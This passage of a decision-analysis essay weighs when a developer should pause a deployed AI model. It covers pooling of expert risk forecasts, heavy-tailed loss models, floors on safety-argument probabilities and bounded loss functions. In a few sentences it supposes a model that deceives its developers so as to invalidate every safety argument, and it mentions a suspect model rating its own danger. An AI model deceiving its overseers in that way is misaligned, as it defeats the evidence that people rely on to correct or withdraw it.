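Nobody on the panel necessarily believes that, because different experts rated different risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, says that the 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, but the paper says that the figures summarise belief rather than real-world frequencies. An analyst who multiplied each risk's probability by $100 billion and added the results would get an expected loss of at least $210 billion. If each catastrophe appears under four headings, that sum counts it four times.

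### The disagreement between 0.001 and 0.25

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters argued in teams and revised their forecasts over several months. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on short-term forecasting questions, mostly about world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity to extinction or near it by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The gap narrowed little during the tournament.

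The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned side, all domain experts, started with a median probability of 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, started at 0.1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the final figures as 20% and 0.12%. Both sides had spent weeks on each other's arguments, so the remaining disagreement wasn't simply due to being unaware of them.

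The two sides were closer on some related questions. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the institute asked instead about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the median answer rose to 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants. For a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were about 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could cause a disaster and how complete it would be.

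### Pooling the two answers

A developer deciding about a pause needs one probability, and combining several experts' probabilities into one is called pooling. Suppose one expert gives 0.001 and another 0.25 for the chance that the model in the pause example causes a $10 billion loss within four weeks. This example reuses the participants' numbers only to illustrate a disagreement of that size. Their estimates covered all AI until 2100. Spread evenly over the roughly 1,000 four-week periods until then, those estimates come to about 1 in a million and 3 in 10,000 per period.

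The arithmetic mean is (0.001 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or about 0.126. The main alternative works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1/999 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is

√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.0183

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.018. With a $10 billion loss and a $200 million pause, the break-even probability is 0.02.

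| Method | Pooled probability | Expected loss of keeping the model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.126 | $1.26 billion | Pause |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.018 | $179 million | Keep |

The two methods lead to different decisions only for losses between about $1.6 billion and $11 billion. Both lead to keeping the model deployed for a $1 billion loss and pausing it for a $100 billion loss.

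The arithmetic mean is the right method if the experts hold rival theories and the developer has no idea which is correct. The expected loss then has an equal chance of being $10 million or $2.5 billion, which averages to $1.26 billion. Even if the developer trusts the concerned expert less than the other, pausing is better as long as the concerned expert has at least an 8% chance of being right. With weighted geometric pooling, that expert would need 52% of the weight for pausing to be better.

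The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts have the same evidence and each misjudges its strength by some random factor. Each expert's odds are then as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, so the errors tend to cancel. In tests on geopolitical questions, methods based on the geometric mean of odds have often beaten the arithmetic mean.

Geometric pooling also gives the same answer whether the developer pools before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Geometric pooling gives 5.2% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 30% if the developer pools first and 25% if each expert updates first. If the experts hold rival theories, 30% is correct, because the result is also evidence for the theory of the expert who thought a catastrophe more likely, so that expert's weight should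 rise.

On the other hand, geometric pooling can badly understate a risk when experts split it into parts. Suppose the first expert gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe through hacking and 0.1% through a pandemic, the second gives the reverse, and the two catastrophes can't both happen. The experts agree that the total chance is 20.1%. Pooling each part geometrically and then adding gives only 3.1%. An analyst who uses geometric pooling should therefore add up each expert's risks first. The arithmetic mean gives 20.1% in either order.

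The geometric method is also vulnerable to very low answers, and the arithmetic mean to very high ones. If the sceptic says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric result falls from 1.8% to 0.06%, while the arithmetic mean stays close to 12.5%. A single zero makes the geometric result zero. With the arithmetic mean, one person on a panel of 20 who answers 90% adds 4.5 percentage points to the result, enough to force a pause in this example whatever the other 19 answer.

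Some forecasters also push the pooled answer away from 50%, a step called extremising. They argue that experts who each hold different evidence would be more confident if they could combine it. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5, for example, would turn 1.8% into about 0.25%. Extremising has improved accuracy on ordinary questions, but it is risky for a rare catastrophe. The experts may all be relying on the same few arguments, in which case extremising would make the group far too confident that the catastrophe won't happen.

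The dispute between sceptics and concerned experts looks much more like a disagreement between theories than random error around a shared estimate. Weeks of discussion should have reduced random error, but the two sides moved very little. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better choice here, provided the developer first asks whether each theory deserves substantial weight.

### Weak points and possible repairs

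Forecasters improve by learning when they were wrong, but catastrophes are so rare that they provide almost no feedback. Suppose an expert assigns a probability of one in a thousand to events that actually happen one time in a hundred. Someone would need to check about 300 of these forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the events occur. Cooke's seed questions help only if skill at estimating ordinary quantities carries over to very small probabilities.

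Forecasting tournaments can score people on earlier events that might lead to a catastrophe. *Improving judgments of existential risk* points out that this helps only if those events are precursors. The 2022 tournament used another approach, rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful work on questions that nobody can score for decades, but it also rewards forecasters for sharing the group's mistakes.

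There is some evidence of how accurate forecasters are on related questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

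That is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.001 somewhat less weight, since rapid progress raises most people's estimates of the risk, but not a reason to adopt 0.25. Someone can be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about how often powerful AI leads to disaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

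Small changes in wording can also change what a number means. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar error in the institute's report on its own panel. Respondents had forecast how panel members would later judge AI progress, but the report presented their answers as probabilities of the progress itself. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance might still predict that almost nobody on the panel will choose "rapid". The institute corrected the text but said its main findings still held.

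Discussion rounds help somewhat, because experts can discover that they have read a question differently. They help less when the question itself is vague. The MIT study didn't specify any policies in its "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, to avoid anchoring the experts' answers. Two experts could therefore both answer 12% while imagining quite different policies.

The choice of experts can also skew the estimates. The MIT study let people nominate themselves, and of the 826 people it could track because they were invited directly or referred by colleagues, 20% completed the survey. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers and to answer a survey about them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts rated only their own fields, where they may be especially worried. They respond that generalists don't know enough to compare 24 technical risks.

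Estimates can vary widely depending on which group is asked. For the smaller harm event by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts for the pessimism it has measured in them. The questions used to measure that pessimism included no catastrophes, so the same correction may not be reliable for forecasts of catastrophic losses.

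### Language models in place of experts

Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and a particular danger, and that workshop participants disagreed about whether language models could stand in for them. Murray and colleagues have a model play five invented specialists, one of them an experienced leader of simulated attacks. As each specialist, the model analyses what a benchmark task requires, gives a range, checks itself for overconfidence and settles on an estimate. Murray and colleagues then average the estimates.

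The estimates were consistent, differing by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers used two benchmarks that test similar skills. But this is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five specialists were roles played by the same model and share its blind spots. Averaging would cancel some of the individual errors of five human experts, but it doesn't remove a bias that all five roles share.

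Language models have since become much better forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the open problem is how far this extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions. The pause decision depends on a conditional question about how likely a catastrophe is if the model stays in use.

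The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already uses several companies' models to estimate catastrophic risks every week. Each model does its own research and gives a probability with reasons, and the institute presents the results as a supplement to human judgement. Using several models should reduce the effect of errors peculiar to one of them, but models trained on much of the same text will still share many errors. In the pause example, the developer also shouldn't rely on the suspect model, or a closely related one, to estimate how dangerous the suspect model is.

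Cooke's method suits language models in one respect, because they can answer thousands of seed questions. The questions must concern events after the model's training ended, and the model must not be able to look up the answers. Even then, a good score on questions about next month's cyberattacks would not show whether the model can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe from a one-in-a-million one.

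## Heavy-tailed losses and errors in the risk model

Many of the calculations so far assign a catastrophe a single loss, such as $100 billion. In the pause example, though, any loss above $1 billion is a catastrophe, and some catastrophes would be millions of times larger than others. When losses vary that much, an analyst has no typical loss to multiply by the probability of a catastrophe. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) criticises yes-or-no forecasts of a "collapse" or "disaster" for this reason.

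### How rare events dominate an average

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. As Chen and Wang (2024) define it in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, the chance that a loss *X* exceeds some amount *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*θ* ÷ *x*)<sup>*α*</sup>

where *θ* is the smallest possible loss and *α* is the tail exponent. The lower the exponent, the heavier the tail. If *α* is above 1, the average loss is

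mean = *α* × *θ* ÷ (*α* − 1)

If the minimum loss is $1 billion, the mean loss is $2 billion for an exponent of 2 and $11 billion for an exponent of 1.1. The median loss rises much less, from $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. The break-even probability for the $200 million pause falls from 0.1 to 0.018.

The extra expected loss comes from very rare events. Losses above *x* contribute a share of (*θ* ÷ *x*)<sup>*α* − 1</sup> to the mean. With an exponent of 2, half the mean comes from losses above $2 billion, and a quarter of catastrophes are that large. With an exponent of 1.1, half comes from losses more than 1,024 times the minimum, and only one catastrophe in 2,048 is that large. An analyst with perfect records of 100 past catastrophes would have a 95% chance of finding no loss that large.

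If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. At exactly 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add as much to the mean as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, or in any later tenfold range. Real losses have limits, but Chen and Wang use infinite-mean models because these models often fit the data better, and they warn that imposing a limit can give misleading results. The table shows how much the limit matters when the minimum loss is $1 billion and any loss above the limit is counted as equal to it.

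| Tail exponent | Mean with no limit | Mean with a $10 trillion limit | Mean with an $80 quadrillion limit | Break-even probability with the $80 quadrillion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | $7 billion | $9.4 billion | 0.021 |
| 1 | Infinite | $10 billion | $19 billion | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | Infinite | $98 billion | $3.6 trillion | 0.000055 |

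With an exponent of 0.6, raising the limit from a million deaths to eight billion multiplies the mean by 37. About 98% of the $3.6 trillion comes from the 1 in 250 catastrophes that cost more than $10 trillion.

### Exponents from past disasters

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Their estimate corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.6. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, but they call the infinite mean only apparent because deaths can't exceed the world's population. With that limit, they calculate an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

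Only about 25 epidemics were large enough to be included in that estimate. Its standard error gives a rough 95% range of 0.4 to 1.7 for the exponent, so we can't tell from the data whether the mean is finite, even if the Pareto model is right.

The mean may be finite, however. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution, whose mean is finite, fits the same epidemics equally well. The fitted exponent also kept rising as Corral raised the minimum size for an epidemic to count, and random data from the log-normal did the same. But a finite mean can still be large. With world population as a limit, Corral's log-normal has a mean of about 14 million deaths, nearly three times the average in the record.

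War deaths vary just as much. The median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*). From 95 such wars, Clauset (2019, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*) estimated an exponent equivalent to 0.53. The published figure is 1.53 because it describes the probability density, whose exponent is one higher. With a tail this heavy, decades with few large wars are normal. Clauset calculates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to continue for about another century before statisticians could distinguish it from luck.

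The newer study also offers an explanation for the tail. From one year to the next, fighting is about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Because these changes multiply over the years, a few wars become enormous. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, which limits their size. A developer could similarly ask whether anything would slow an AI accident as it grew.

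The studies of cyber losses that Chen and Wang survey give exponents of 0.6 to 0.7, which imply an infinite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports infinite-mean losses across most business sectors between 2008 and 2020. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which uses complaints about cyberattacks, gives estimates equivalent to about 1.2, where the mean is finite and only six times the minimum loss. Whether cyber losses have a finite mean therefore seems to depend on whose records the analyst uses.

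For AI catastrophes, a developer would have to borrow a tail exponent or ask experts for one, and the experts may disagree. In SaferAI's ransomware exercise, Murray and colleagues found that estimates of AI's effect on quantities, including the damage from an attack, varied much more than estimates of its effect on probabilities.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance can produce a heavy tail even if the underlying process doesn't have one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers a person who consumes one unit today and an uncertain amount *C* in the distant future, after any climate damage. An extra unit is worth more to someone who has less, and its value is *C*<sup>−*η*</sup>, where *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption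 has fallen to a tenth of today's level.

The theorem concerns how much the person would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit in the future:

E[*M*] = *β* × average of *C*<sup>−*η*</sup>

where *β* is a discount for the delay. Suppose the logarithm of *C* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the person knows how wide the curve is, the average is finite, because the probability of extreme poverty shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit grows.

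In reality, the person has to estimate the width from a limited number of observations and can't rule out a very wide curve. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink much more slowly. Suppose they shrink with the tenth power of distance. As the logarithm of *C* falls from −10 to −20, the probability density becomes about 1,000 times smaller, but an extra unit becomes 485 million times more valuable. Further out, the value keeps growing faster than the density shrinks, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

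Weitzman accepts that nobody would pay an infinite price. To get a finite one, he assumes a minimum level of consumption needed to survive, and calculates it from a figure similar to the value of a statistical life. If that figure is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and an extra unit of consumption at that minimum is worth roughly 10,000 times as much as today. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra unit is worth roughly a million times as much. Under the dismal theorem, E[*M*] grows without limit as this figure rises. The figure for the survival of civilisation is unknown but presumably very large.

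### When the theorem fails

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. In the example above, a logarithm of −10 means 1/22,000 of today's consumption, which is too little to live on, and the infinity comes from even lower levels. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus points out that a society with these preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. Some theorists avoid this result by capping the measure of loss, and others by ignoring tiny probabilities.

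Nordhaus also argues that the tail must be very heavy for the theorem to hold. In his simplified version, risk aversion must exceed the Pareto exponent by more than one. He measured exponents of about 2.3 to 4.5 for severe falls in countries' output, and concluded that an exponent of 3 would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. However, his threshold looks too high by one. If 1 ÷ *C* has a Pareto tail with exponent 3, the average of *C*<sup>−*η*</sup> is already infinite when *η* is 3. At the lowest exponent he measured, risk aversion of 2.3 would be enough, which is not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman uses.

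Another objection is that physics may limit the damage. Using ice-core data, Nordhaus puts an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out the infinite result. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), which answers an earlier version of these criticisms, Weitzman replies that the price then becomes finite but still depends heavily on how the analyst cut off the tail. I think he is right, and the bottom row of the table above has the same problem. The theorem is a good reason to check how much a recommendation depends on the assumed worst case, though not to spend everything on one danger.

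Nordhaus suggests repeating the calculation with more and more remote events included, to see whether the best policy stops changing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2.5% chance of a catastrophe during the four weeks, with a minimum loss of $1 billion and an exponent of 1.1. If the developer counts only losses up to $1 trillion, the expected loss from keeping the model running is $137 million, so it keeps the model running. If it counts losses up to $1 quadrillion, the expected loss rises to $206 million, and it should pause. With no limit, the expected loss is $275 million, so pausing remains the best policy as larger losses are included. With an exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss would keep rising until the calculation reached some maximum possible loss.

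The theorem also does not compare policies. If the worst outcomes are equally likely under every policy, they cancel out of the comparison, however bad they are. A developer deciding whether to pause a model should therefore count only the tail risk that a pause would remove, which excludes any catastrophe that a rival's model would cause anyway.

Weitzman concedes that the climate problem would be far simpler if people could wait, see how bad things were getting and then reverse course. Developers can reverse course more easily than climate policymakers, because they can withdraw a model within hours. That helps with harm that builds up slowly, but not with harm that is sudden or continues after the model is switched off.

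### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities usually come from an argument, because nobody can observe a one-in-a-billion event often enough to count it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

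P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* given *A*.

Suppose a safety argument puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total probability is then (0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01), or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the argument's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

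A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

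Their closest example to an AI safety case is the report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. Some people feared that it would create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. Physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying stars, and calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the calculation was flawed.

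Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate probability of catastrophe if the argument fails.

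### A floor under the estimate for a deployed model

In the one-in-a-billion example, refining the argument until it gives one in a trillion would leave the total risk at one in 100,000. The developer's estimate can't go below the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is.

The floor's effect on the decision depends on the size of the loss. For an $80 quadrillion catastrophe, the argument's own probability gives an expected loss of $80 million, so the developer would keep the model running. The full probability gives $800 billion, so the developer should pause. For a $100 billion catastrophe, even the full probability gives an expected loss of only $1 million, so the floor doesn't change the decision.

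To lower the floor, the developer has to make a serious flaw less likely. Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular case, and mistakes in the calculation. For a deployed AI model, the theory might be that dangerous abilities would show up in tests. The model of the case would include the list of ways the AI could cause harm and the safeguards assumed to be working. Anthropic's failure to filter its contractors' traffic for 11 months would be a flaw of this second kind. A bug in the code that scores the tests would be a calculation error.

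A second argument can also help if it doesn't depend on the first. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that any black holes it created would not be dangerous. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they lost their charge too, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

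In the pause example, two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, would have a one in 10,000 chance of both failing. If the risk in that case were still one in 1,000, the floor would fall to one in 10 million. A third such argument would lower it to one in a billion, below the break-even probability for an $80 quadrillion loss. But if there were a one in 1,000 chance that the model was deceiving its developers in a way that invalidated every argument, the floor would stay at one in a million or higher, however many arguments they added.

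### Is the floor only another guess?

Both numbers used to calculate the floor are guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely a disaster is if a safety argument fails. A critic could reasonably say that the formula replaces a careful calculation with two invented figures.

Leaving the figures out is also a guess, because it means assuming the argument can't be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Nobody could be confident enough in an argument about untested physics to justify a number that small.

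The developer can also try a range of guesses. If the chance of a flaw is between 0.1% and 10%, and the risk given a flaw is between one in 100,000 and one in 100, the floor is between one in 100 million and one in 1,000. Every value in this wide range supports pausing if the loss would be $80 quadrillion, and none does if it would be $100 billion. The choice depends on the guess only for losses in between, such as $10 trillion, and in those cases the developer would do better to look for flaws than to refine the original calculation.

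Errors can make an estimate of an ordinary probability too high or too low. But when an estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be much higher and only very slightly lower.

A more serious worry is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. A developer has to make the same comparison, because pausing a model could also contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sending users to a less safe rival. At a loss of $80 quadrillion, an added risk of 2.5 in a billion carries an expected loss equal to the whole cost of the pause, so the developer needs a reason to think that keeping the model is more dangerous. Evidence of misalignment is such a reason, but the mere possibility of a flaw in the safety argument isn't,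 because the argument that pausing is safe might also be flawed.

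## Whether the measure of loss should have a ceiling

A developer who values human extinction at $80 quadrillion has to pause a model on almost any suspicion. The developer could instead use a bounded loss function, which rises more and more slowly as the harm grows and never passes a ceiling. Most arguments about such ceilings come from philosophers and economists who study hypothetical gambles with unlimited stakes.

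### St Petersburg and the mugger

In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4), and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet half of all players win only $2, and few people would pay even $50 to play.

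Real casinos have limited money. If this one could pay no more than $80 quadrillion, a ticket would be worth about $57. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. This makes the original game's value finite, but in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that a casino could make the prizes grow fast enough for the value to become infinite again. A limit on how much any prize can be worth to the player prevents this.

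Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises a reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

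*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a stranger who defends Pascal. The stranger argues that another magician might reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. The stranger adds that anyone with such powers would hardly need 10 livres, so the mugger's request is evidence against his story.

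This "many muggers" reply works only if the two possibilities are almost equally likely. If Pascal thinks the second magician is even 1% less likely than the first, paying still has an expected gain of one happy day. The reply also fails when there is evidence on only one side. Hiller and Hasan accept that the small harm from an unnecessary car journey counts, because driving is more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it. Evidence of misalignment similarly breaks the symmetry between running a model and pausing it.

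### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that the problem extends well beyond expected value. In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

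| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | Less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every trade looks excellent, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Francis's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, replaces the years with lives saved. This makes turning down a trade harder to defend. A person might reasonably lose interest in living a billion years, but the billionth person's life matters as much to them as the first person's does to them.

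The proof uses three definitions. A theory is reckless if, for any sure benefit and any positive probability, some finite benefit at that probability would be better. It is timid if there is some benefit for which a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in size, however strictly one defines "slight". It is non-transitive if *A* can be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, without *A* being better than *C*. If a theory is not timid, the devil can keep offering better tickets with slightly lower probabilities until the probability is as low as he likes. If the theory is also transitive, the final ticket is better than the original, so the theory is reckless.

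The same proof works for harms. On a reckless theory, a developer should accept a large certain loss to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently larger one. Under the expected-loss rule, the measure of loss must have a ceiling to prevent this conclusion.

### A ceiling in the pause example

A simple function with a ceiling is

measured loss = *K* × (1 − exp(−*x* ÷ *K*))

where *x* is the original loss in dollars and *K* is the ceiling. When *x* is far below *K*, the measured loss is almost exactly *x*. When *x* equals *K*, it is 63% of *K*, and beyond that it levels off. The table applies several ceilings to the $200 million pause, with a million deaths valued at $10 trillion and extinction at $80 quadrillion.

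| Ceiling | Break-even probability for extinction | Extinction compared with a million deaths | Chance of extinction as bad as a million certain deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 in a billion | 8,000 times as bad | 1 in 8,000 |
| $80 quadrillion | 4 in a billion | About 5,100 times | 1 in 5,100 |
| $1 quadrillion | 2 in 10 million | 100 times | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 2 in 100,000 | 1.6 times | 63% |

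Even the lowest ceiling hardly changes the break-even probability for smaller catastrophes, which stays at about 0.002 for a $100 billion loss. For extinction, the break-even probability rises 8,000-fold, so a developer could again justify running a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

The drawback of a ceiling is that it can favor risking extinction over accepting a smaller, certain loss. A $10 trillion ceiling implies that the developer should prefer a 60% chance of extinction to the certain deaths of a million people. With a $1 quadrillion ceiling, it should still prefer a 0.9% chance of extinction to those deaths. Beckstead and Thomas consider a limit on badness especially hard to defend, both because of this implication and because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

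Choosing a ceiling is a moral judgment that the developer can't settle by measurement. Surveys and wage data can be used to estimate the value of small risks to individuals, but not to decide whether the second billion deaths should count for less than the first. The developer can probably best make that judgment by using the last column of the table. For example, a board that would refuse to risk a 1% chance of extinction to save a million people has rejected every ceiling of $1 quadrillion or less.

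A board should also settle the question of a ceiling before it sees the safety evidence. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, any ceiling below $200 trillion is low enough to avoid a pause, so a developer that wants to keep selling the model could choose a ceiling to get that result.

### Other people's disasters, and gains

A ceiling also makes the decision depend on harm that the developer can't affect. Suppose a rival's model has the same fault and would kill a different million people in exactly the circumstances in which the developer's model would kill a million. Pausing would still save a million lives. But with a $10 trillion ceiling, the second million deaths add only $2.3 trillion to the measured loss, compared with $6.3 trillion for the first. The break-even probability rises from about 3 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, so the developer has less reason to pause because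 other people would die too.

Beckstead and Thomas object that, on a timid theory, events in a distant, unreachable galaxy can affect whether it is better to create a trillion times more happy lives at a trillion times the probability.

The exponential formula has another fault if the developer also applies it to benefits. A benefit is a negative loss, and the formula puts no ceiling on negative losses, so the value it assigns to a benefit grows exponentially. With *K* at $10 trillion, a $100 trillion gain counts as about $220 quadrillion. Under the formula, the developer should then accept a gamble with a 1-in-20,000 chance of that gain and extinction otherwise. A ceiling on gains as well would prevent this, but the developer would then have to choose what counts as zero, and that choice could change the decision.

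A ceiling has less effect if a developer is unsure whether there should be one. Suppose it is 99% confident in the $10 trillion ceiling and gives a 1% chance to the view that there should be none. If it averages over the two views, extinction counts as about $810 trillion and the break-even probability is about 2.5 in 10 million, 80 times lower than with the ceiling alone. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that anyone who treats moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty and gives any credence to a reckless theory ends up with reckless preferences.

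The developer could avoid this by acting only on the moral theory it thinks most likely, but then a theory in which it has 49% confidence could count for nothing.

### Arguments for accepting recklessness

Given these drawbacks, some philosophers would rather accept recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's main argument for fanaticism concerns the ancient Indus Valley, and Russell (2021) restates that argument in a general form in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*.

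Suppose someone thinks that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is not better than a modest benefit that is certain. Learning that a known number of happy lives were lived in the distant past should not change that judgment. But nobody knows how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, and Wilkinson shows that sufficiently wide uncertainty about this can reverse the ranking. When the unknown value of those past lives is added to both options, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Almost every decision theorist accepts that such an option is better.

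So this person should now prefer the risky option. But the person would stop preferring it if archaeologists found out exactly what had happened, whatever that was. Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd to keep a preference while knowing that any possible discovery would overturn it, and thinks recklessness is easier to accept.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) criticizes the view that some sure improvement is always worth more than a sufficiently small change in the probability of a much better outcome. The problem appears in a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results, each of which gives someone 1,001 happy years. A first trade adds a year to 999 of the results and cuts the other to one year. A second adds a year to every result except one that has not yet been cut, which it cuts to two years, and so on. Each trade offers a small improvement in exchange for a 1-in-1,000 chance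 of a large loss. Someone who accepts 1,000 such trades ends up with 1,000 years for certain instead of 1,001.

A developer with a bounded loss function avoids this trap, because at some point the expected loss from another trade exceeds the gain. Tarsney argues that, for the same reason, a bound doesn't stop people from making large sacrifices for tiny changes in probability. Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is already 99%. With a $10 trillion ceiling, a $200 million pause adds nothing to the measured loss if the world ends anyway, so its expected cost is only $2 million. The developer should then pause if doing so reduces the chance of extinction by at least 2 in 10 million, rather than the 2 in 100,000 required without the other risks.

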